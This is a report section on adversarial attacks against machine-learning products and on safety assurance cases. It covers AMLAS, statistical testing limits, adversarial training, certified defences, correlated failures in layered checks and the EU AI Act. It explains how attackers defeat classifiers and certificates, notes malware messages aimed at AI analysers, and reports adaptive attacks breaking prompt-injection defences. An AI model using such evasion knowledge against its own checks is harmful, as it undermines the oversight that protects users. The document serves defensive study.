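The grade for payment fraud depends on what counts as an attack on a model. Card testing attacks the product and may exploit the model's threshold, but there is no public evidence that criminals build substitute models as the researchers did.

Raff and colleagues cite a 2021 survey that documented no practical attacks on recommendation systems in the wild, yet fake accounts are common and sellers have bought reviews for years. The disagreement is partly about whether simple manipulation counts as adversarial machine learning. It should, because fake behaviour corrupts the data the model learns from, even if nobody calculates the best way to fake it. There is weaker evidence on how much fake accounts change what real people see.

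Criminals have attacked identity verification products, but these attacks are better evidence of a weakness in how the products receive video than in how they match faces.

Some malware contains messages addressed to AI systems that might analyze it, but none is known to have worked, so these messages don't justify a higher grade. Packing is common, but it also hides files from signature-based detection, so its use doesn't show that the attacker was targeting a model.

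Researchers intercepted medical scans on a working hospital's network, which makes tampering more plausible, but they didn't corrupt a real patient's diagnosis.

The grades partly reflect which companies disclose attacks. Google published its account of the attempts on Gmail, but banks usually keep such details private, so payment fraud detection may deserve a higher grade than outsiders can give it.

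## How a product with a machine-learning component is shown to be acceptable

A product can go years without a reported attack and still be easy to attack, so a hospital or bank needs a better reason to rely on it than a clean record. Makers of aircraft, railway signals and nuclear plants often give such reasons in an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a product is acceptably safe or secure for a stated use. If the argument covers only safety, engineers call it a safety case.

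### Claims, arguments and evidence

For example, a hospital might use software that sorts chest X-rays so that a radiologist reads the urgent ones first. Its maker claims that it recognises at least 95% of urgent X-rays, and the evidence is a test in which it recognised 970 out of 1,000. To connect this evidence to the claim, the maker must argue that the test X-rays resemble the hospital's own, that their urgent labels are correct, and that the hospital will run the version that was tested. This argument needs the closest reading, because the claim can be false even if the test result is accurate.

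Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assurance 2.0* (2020) asks the writers of a case to search systematically for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt it. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes two kinds. A rebutting defeater suggests that a claim is false, as when another hospital finds that the software misses 12% of urgent X-rays. An undercutting defeater removes the support for a claim that may still be true, as when someone discovers that the model was trained on earlier X-rays of the patients it was tested on.

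A defeater that the maker can't answer becomes a residual doubt, which somebody must accept before the product goes into use. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) points out that Assurance 2.0 doesn't define how much residual doubt is acceptable. Practitioners have to set that limit for each product.

If a case rests on ten independent assumptions and each is 95% likely to hold, the chance that all ten hold is only about 60%. Total doubt is hard to calculate this way in practice, because the 95% is usually a guess and the assumptions are rarely independent. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) maintains that no single number can express confidence in a case. Graydon and Holloway reviewed the proposed methods of calculation in 2017 and showed that they could produce implausible results.

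### A chest X-ray product in six stages

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out the best-known method for building a safety case around a trained model. The method has six stages, and developers may have to return to an earlier stage if they find a problem in a later one. As an example, suppose that the X-ray product looks for collapsed lungs and that a radiologist eventually reads every X-ray, so a mistake by the model causes a delay. The targets below are invented.

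In the first stage, which sets the scope, the hospital decides that no patient with a collapsed lung should wait more than an hour for a reading because of the software. The developers then work out how much meeting this requirement depends on the model and how much on the queue, the network and the radiologist. If a radiologist reads every X-ray within an hour anyway, the model matters much less. Hawkins and colleagues also want the developers to consider automation bias, because a radiologist may look less carefully at an X-ray that the software has put at the bottom of the list.

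In the second stage, the developers turn the hospital's aim into measurable requirements. The model might have to flag 95% of collapsed lungs and no more than 10% of other X-rays. Under AMLAS, developers must always set requirements for robustness too, so the model might have to meet these targets on every type of scanner in the hospital and on images rotated by up to 15 degrees. Neither percentage follows directly from the one-hour limit, so experts have to judge whether a product that meets them would keep patients safe, or test this in a simulation.

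The third stage concerns data. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*, a 2019 paper by Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson that influenced AMLAS, says data should be relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. X-rays from scanners the hospital doesn't own may not be relevant. Hawkins and colleagues illustrate poor balance with a kidney-failure model whose training data came from a group that was 93.6% male. They also require a separate set of verification data. A different team collects this data to try to make the model fail, and keeps it hidden from the developers.

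Accurate labels can be hard to get. Hawkins and colleagues cite a retinal model whose errors fell by 30% when three specialists discussed each disputed label instead of taking a majority vote. *Cross-modal triage network* (2026) gives a more worrying example with chest X-rays. On 100 cases, the model's urgency ratings closely matched reference labels produced by language-processing software, with an agreement score of 0.88, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would give. But an independent radiologist's agreement with the same labels was only 0.10. The audit found that the model had rated 39 cases too urgent and 29 not urgent enough. The paper calls this pattern reassuring because underrating urgency is the more dangerous error and was the less common. That is generous, since the model underrated 29 of 100 cases, although a single radiologist is also an imperfect standard.

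In the fourth stage, the developers train several models, choose one and record their reasons in a log. Models that meet every requirement may still make different mistakes, so the developers should explain, for example, why they chose a model that raises more false alarms but misses fewer collapsed lungs.

In the fifth stage, verification, an independent team tests the chosen model on the hidden data. It may also be able to prove mathematically that the model meets some requirements. The team should check results for separate groups of patients, because a good average can hide poor performance in some of them. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues reported in 2020 that a model for detecting collapsed lungs had an AUC of 0.94 for patients who already had a chest drain and 0.77 for those who didn't. A drain is the treatment for a collapsed lung, so the model did best on the patients who least needed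 an urgent reading.

In the sixth stage, the developers put the model into the hospital's system. At first it can rank X-rays in the background, without showing anyone the result, so that the developers can compare its ranking with what the radiologists find. They also record the mistakes they expect and design a response to each. Any later update has to go through this stage again.

### What happened when people used the method

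*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) contains a complete AMLAS safety case for SMIRK, an emergency braking system that detects pedestrians. Borg and colleagues believe it was the first full use of AMLAS by people who hadn't helped to write it. The case needed 34 pieces of documented evidence, even though SMIRK runs only in a simulator, on a rural road with little variation.

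The model failed one of its requirements, which allowed at most one false detection per 1,000 images within 80 metres. It produced about two. The researchers therefore added a second network that rejects objects unlike those in the training data, which reduced false detections to 0.015% of images. But this network also rejected real people, and the number of pedestrians missed within 80 metres rose from 210 to 2,972, out of roughly 152,000. SMIRK still met its limits, so the researchers could truthfully report in the safety case that it satisfied every requirement.

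The averages also obscured SMIRK's poor detection of partly hidden pedestrians. It missed 22% of them, but they appeared in only 1,031 of the 208,884 verification images. Borg and colleagues reported this problem and warned that a simulator contains only what somebody has put there, so the model had been exposed to very few of the real-world objects it might mistake for a person. The safety case excludes deliberate attacks.

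*Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) applies the principles of AMLAS to a research model that recommends doses of fluids and blood-pressure drugs for patients with sepsis. The researchers defined four hazardous decisions, such as leaving very low blood pressure almost untreated. Doctors had made one of these decisions at 21,489 of 984,269 points in past hospital records. After the researchers retrained the model with a penalty for such decisions, it chose them at 18,929 points, 12% fewer than the doctors.

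This result is weaker than it sounds, because the researchers tested the retrained model on the same kinds of decision they had trained it to avoid, and nobody treated a patient on its advice. The definitions of those decisions are also debatable. Doctors had left very low blood pressure almost untreated in 54% of the cases where it occurred, and Festor and colleagues suggest that some did so deliberately because the patient was otherwise fairly well. The researchers call their approach necessary but not sufficient.

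Laher, Brackstone and colleagues (2022), in *Review of the Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems*, consulted manufacturers and found AMLAS useful for healthcare, but thought the manufacturers would benefit from more specific advice. The NHS has since published *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning*. AMLAS was written mainly for models that learn from labelled examples before release, so *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts it to models that learn by trial and reward. Paterson, Hawkins and Picardi (2025), in *Safety assurance of Machine Learning for autonomous systems*, point to uses of AMLAS in healthcare, cars and aerospace.

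For the products in this report, the largest gap in AMLAS is its limited coverage of attacks. It mentions adversarial behaviour as one possible source of bad input, but its discussion of robustness is mostly about rain, worn sensors and unusual patients. A bank or antivirus company could follow all six stages without asking anyone to try to fool the model.

### Three million trials

Testing can put a limit on how often a product fails, but the limit comes down slowly. As with the antivirus tests, a product that passes $n$ independent trials without a failure could still have a true failure rate $p$ of about $3/n$, at 95% confidence. A single failure raises the limit to about $4.7/n$, so the developers need over half as many trials again:

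| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 |
| More than 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| More than 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 4.7 million |

Only X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung count as trials of whether the X-ray product misses one. If 1 X-ray in 100 shows a collapsed lung, 3 million trials would take 300 million X-rays. The trials must also be independent. Developers learn much less from ten X-rays of the same patient than from ten X-rays of different patients.

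Showing that a product is safe by testing alone was impractical long before machine learning. The strictest level in IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, allows fewer than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours of continuous use. To show this by testing alone, a company would need 300 million hours without a failure, or about 34,000 years on one machine. For conventional software, engineers rely partly on a design simple enough to inspect, but a neural network with millions of weights is too complex to inspect in that way.

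### When an attacker chooses the inputs

The $3/n$ limit applies only if the product meets the same mix of inputs in use as in the test. Suppose the mix changes, but no input becomes more than $M$ times as likely as before. The failure rate can then rise by at most the same factor, so the limit becomes

$$p_{\text{new}}\le\frac{3M}{n}$$

This is tolerable for modest drift. If a flu epidemic makes some kinds of X-ray five times as common, a limit of 1 in a million becomes 5 in a million.

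An attacker can make $M$ very large. If an altered file would turn up once in 10 billion ordinary files and the attacker sends only that file, $M$ is 10 billion. After 3 million trials without a failure, the formula then gives a limit of 10,000, which is useless because a failure rate can't exceed 1. The trials were also unlikely to reveal the weakness. A product that fails on one ordinary input in 10 million has a 74% chance of passing 3 million trials, and an attacker who finds one of those inputs can make the product fail every time.

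Testers can establish a partial limit on the failure rate under attack by counting each attack as a trial, as laboratories do in liveness tests. But that limit covers only the attacks they tried, not an attacker who learns from each rejected attempt.

### Training a model on its own worst cases

Researchers have tried to make the model itself harder to fool. In adversarial training, the developer attacks the model during training and teaches it the right answer to each attack. Madry and colleagues gave the standard form in 2017:

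$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $x$ for an input, $y$ for its correct label and $L$ for the loss, which measures how wrong the model's answer is. The inner part searches for the change $\delta$, no larger than $\varepsilon$, that raises the loss the most. The outer part then adjusts the weights to reduce that loss, averaged over the training data.

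In practice, software searches in a series of small steps for the worst change. With ten steps, each round of training takes about eleven times as much computing as usual. Raff and colleagues put the total at 100 to over 1,000 times the computing needed for an ordinary model, presumably because robust models also tend to be larger and to train for longer. The search may miss the worst change, so a model that resists every attack its developer tried may still fail against a better attack.

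Progress in resisting attacks has been slow even on simple pictures. A standard test uses small photographs in ten categories and lets the attacker change each colour value by up to about 3% of its range. Ordinary models classify nearly all the unaltered photographs correctly. In 2024 Bartoldson and colleagues reached 74% under attack, then a record, and predicted that accuracy would level off at around 90% however much computing anyone used. They estimated that people would also reach only about 90%, because some of the altered photographs no longer look like the original object. If so, part of the gap between 74% and perfect accuracy is due to the test.

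### What a certificate guarantees

A certified defence comes with a proof that no change below a certain size can alter the model's answer. The most widely used method for large networks is randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter developed in 2019. The software makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, and gives the answer that the model $f$ returns most often:

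$$g(x)=\arg\max_{c}\ P\big(f(x+\eta)=c\big),\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

The noise $\eta$ has standard deviation $\sigma$ at each pixel. Let $p_A$ be the probability of the most common answer and $p_B$ that of the runner-up. The smoothed model's answer then can't change if the total length of the alteration is less than

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

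where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. The proof works because a small alteration moves the whole cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so most of the cloud stays where it was and the vote can't shift by much.

Suppose the X-ray model classifies 99% of noisy copies as urgent and the rest as not urgent, with $\sigma=0.5$ on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. The radius is 0.5 × 2.33 = 1.16. The certificate therefore covers turning one pixel from black to white, which is a change of length 1, but not turning two, which is a change of length 1.41. If the attacker spreads the change evenly over an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, the certificate covers a change to each pixel of only about 0.1% of the brightness range.

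The software has to estimate $p_A$ from a sample, so the guarantee also depends on how many copies it tests. Even if 100,000 copies all give the same answer, at 99.9% confidence $p_A$ could be as low as 0.99993, so the radius can't exceed about 1.9. Running a model 100,000 times may be reasonable for one X-ray, but not for every attachment that reaches a mail provider.

On a benchmark with 1,000 categories of photograph, Cohen and colleagues' model gave the right answer with a certified radius of at least 0.5 for 49% of the photographs. In 2022 Carlini and colleagues raised this to 71% by first removing the noise with an image-generating model. That is a large improvement, but a hospital would be unlikely to buy a product whose guarantee failed for three images in ten. A certificate also guarantees only that the answer will stay the same, so if the model misreads the original X-ray, the certificate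 applies to the wrong answer.

### Defences that later failed

Proofs are appealing partly because so many defences without one have failed. Defensive distillation, which Tekeste and colleagues count among the first countermeasures, trained a second network on the probabilities produced by the first. Its inventors reported that it cut the success of attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner soon designed new attacks that succeeded against it every time. In two larger reviews, described in earlier sections, researchers later got around most or all of the defences they examined.

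The same thing has happened with language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) examined 12 recent defences against prompt injection and related attacks. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

A defence's original test results are weak evidence in an assurance case. The case would be more convincing if the maker had paid people to try to break the defence, knowing how it worked, and had reported how long they tried.

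### Why a pixel certificate doesn't cover a forged passport

A certificate's usefulness is limited by how it measures changes to the input. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a network whose output provably stays the same if no pixel changes by more than 0.06. A carmaker can learn very little from this about whether the network will work in the rain, because rain changes the whole image in ways that a limit on each pixel doesn't describe.

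Someone who puts his own photograph on a stolen driving licence changes thousands of pixels by large amounts, so the altered licence lies far outside the certified radius. A larger radius wouldn't help, because the licence and his selfie show the same person, and a certificate would only make the face matcher's correct answer, that they match, more stable.

Files pose a different problem because inserting one byte at the start of a program shifts every later byte by one place. A measure that compares bytes place by place may register this as a huge change. In 2023, Huang and colleagues counted insertions, deletions and replacements instead, and certified a version of the malware detector MalConv against up to 128 such edits, with 91% accuracy. This guarantee is much better suited to files, but the attacks on MalConv described earlier added thousands of bytes, and a malware author who rewrites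 the program isn't limited to 128 edits.

Tekeste and colleagues treat robustness as a property of the model and safety as a property of the whole system. A product can therefore be safe even if its model is vulnerable, as long as something else keeps the model's mistakes from causing harm.

### Two checks that fail together

In a layered defence, an attacker has to pass several different checks. If two checks each miss 10% of attacks, together they miss 1% (10% × 10%) only if their failures are independent. If both miss exactly the same attacks, the product still misses 10%.

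Checks can fail together even if two companies built them separately, because some attacks are hard for everyone. Suppose that one attack in ten is hard, and that for any particular attack the two checks do fail independently:

| Attacks | Share of all attacks | Missed by each check | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 5% | 0.25% |
| Hard | 10% | 55% | 30.25% |
| All | 100% | 10% | 3.25% |

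Each check still misses 10% of attacks overall, but more than 3% of attacks get past both, compared with the 1% that multiplying the two rates suggests. An attacker who works out which attacks are hard to detect will send only those and get past both checks 30% of the time.

Eckhardt and Lee described this effect for ordinary software in 1985. The next year, Knight and Leveson tested it with 27 programs that students at two universities, working separately, had written to the same specification. In a million tests, several programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

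A company has to test its checks together, on the same attacks, and count how often they all fail at once. It should also choose checks that rely on different evidence. For example, a passport chip's digital signature doesn't depend on the video that a face swap falsifies.

Acceptability also depends on whether one check is enough to stop an error. *Evaluating the Performance & Robustness of an AI System for Chest X-ray* describes a product considered by a healthcare organisation in Singapore, which first separates normal X-rays from abnormal ones and then picks out the critical cases among the abnormal. A critical X-ray has to pass both steps to reach the top of the list. If each step recognised 95% of critical cases and their errors were independent, the product would recognise only about 90%, so adding a step of this kind makes the product worse at finding urgent patients.

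### Monitoring, fallback and updates

The evidence in an assurance case starts to go out of date as soon as the product goes into use. AMLAS therefore requires checks that the case's assumptions still hold, for example that incoming X-rays still resemble the training data. Digital Health's *University Hospitals of Leicester evaluates safety of AI software* (2025) reports that the Leicester hospitals are working with a specialist company to check a chest X-ray product on different groups of patients and watch for changes over time.

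Such monitoring can be slow. Suppose the model normally misses 5% of urgent X-rays and a new scanner doubles this to 10%. The hospital would need roughly 220 urgent cases to have a 90% chance of detecting the change, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. At 20 urgent cases a week, that would take 11 weeks, and about 11 extra patients would have waited too long. Triage is easier to monitor than payment blocking, because a radiologist eventually reads every X-ray and supplies the right answer, while a bank does not get one for most of the payments it blocks.

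The product also needs a fallback for inputs that the model can't handle. *AT-CXR* (2025) proposes a system that can issue an answer for a chest X-ray, run a slower analysis that uses more computation, or leave the case to a human reader. This works only if the model's uncertainty predicts its errors well, and an adversarial example can make a model confidently wrong. An attacker can also abuse the fallback by sending so many odd inputs that the human reviewers can't keep up. The maker should therefore decide in advance what happens when the queue is full.

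Updates fix some weaknesses and may introduce others. A new version hasn't passed the old version's trials, so the count $n$ in the $3/n$ limit returns to zero unless the maker can show that the change doesn't affect the claim. Repeating the same test on each new version is unreliable, because an unacceptable version can pass by luck. If the chance of that is 5% and the developers try 20 such versions, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass. This is why, under AMLAS, the verification data is hidden from the developers, and why a maker that releases updates often needs a steady supply of new test cases. Releasing an update to a few sites first, while keeping the old version ready to restore, limits the damage if the test result was wrong.

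### What the standards and the EU AI Act ask for

ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, covers AI in safety functions such as emergency stops. As a technical report, it offers advice but sets no requirements. It sorts AI technology into three classes. Developers can assess the first with existing safety standards and the second with additional methods, but no known methods are enough for the third. The report also describes how to surround an AI component with a conventional safety function, much as a thermal fuse protects the toaster in the first section.

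NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks, by Vassilev and colleagues, is also voluntary. A company can use it as a checklist for its threat analysis, but it isn't a test that a company can pass.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act is binding, but only for high-risk systems. These systems must reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and maintain it throughout their lives, and their makers must state the accuracy in the instructions. The systems must also cope with errors and faults, for example by having backups. If a system continues to learn in use, its maker must limit the risk that biased outputs become training data. Where appropriate, makers must also take measures against data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained models, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. The Act doesn't define what level is appropriate, and technical standards are supposed to supply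 the detail.

An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed these duties, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices. Most of the six products in this report escape them:

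| Product | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Payment fraud detection | No | The entry on credit scoring makes an exception for detecting financial fraud |
| Spam and phishing filters | No | The Act doesn't list them |
| Recommendation systems | Generally no | The Act lists only systems intended to influence votes |
| Malware detection | Generally no | Components used only for cybersecurity don't count as safety components |
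| Remote identity verification | Generally no | The entry on biometrics excludes checks that only confirm a claimed identity |
| Analysis of medical tests | Usually yes | Medical devices that need an outside assessment are high-risk |

The Act's duty to deal with adversarial examples therefore applies mainly to medical software, although nobody has publicly documented such an attack on a real patient's diagnosis. It does not cover spam filters, recommendation systems or identity checks, which criminals have attacked in practice. The Act draws the line this way because it ranks uses by the harm they could do to people's safety and rights, and other laws cover some of the gaps. Medical software may not stay fully covered either, because in December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act under which most of these duties would no longer apply to them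 directly.

### Can an assurance case justify critical use?

Habli, Lawton and Porter, in *Artificial intelligence in health care*, recommend safety cases because writing one exposes hidden assumptions that other people can then challenge. SMIRK's published safety case supports this point. It shows that the simulator contained little variety and that the system performed poorly on partly hidden pedestrians, which an accuracy figure alone would have concealed. McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, in *The Safety of Autonomy*, think that existing safety methods still work for autonomous systems but need additions where a trained model does the perceiving or deciding.

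Critics answer that a safety case can look thorough but rest on untested assumptions. Their best-known example, which did not involve machine learning, is a British Nimrod military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. A 2009 review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the dangers that led to the fire. The people who prepared it had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, so they treated the safety case as paperwork.

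Machine learning raises new concerns about assurance cases. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) argues that AI developers have borrowed techniques such as failure analysis and red teaming, in which a team plays the attacker, without the context that made them useful, and that the adapted versions lack the detail needed to support a full assurance case. Reusing ready-made arguments could add to the problem. According to *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026), most research in this area encourages such reuse, which saves work, but an assumption that was true of one product can be carried unnoticed into the case for another. Even Bloomfield and Rushby, who want to improve assurance cases rather than abandon them, had seen them "floundering" with machine learning and with security.

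The critics are right about cases that rest mainly on the model. Neither test accuracy nor a pixel certificate can show that a model will withstand an attacker who can choose any input, however the argument is arranged. The supporters' position is stronger when the claim is about the whole product and something other than the model limits the harm. A hospital could reasonably accept the X-ray product if a radiologist reads every image within a few hours, because the case then depends largely on staffing and delays, which the hospital can measure. If the hospital later lets the software send patients home without a radiologist's reading, it needs a new case, and the old test results will support very little of it.
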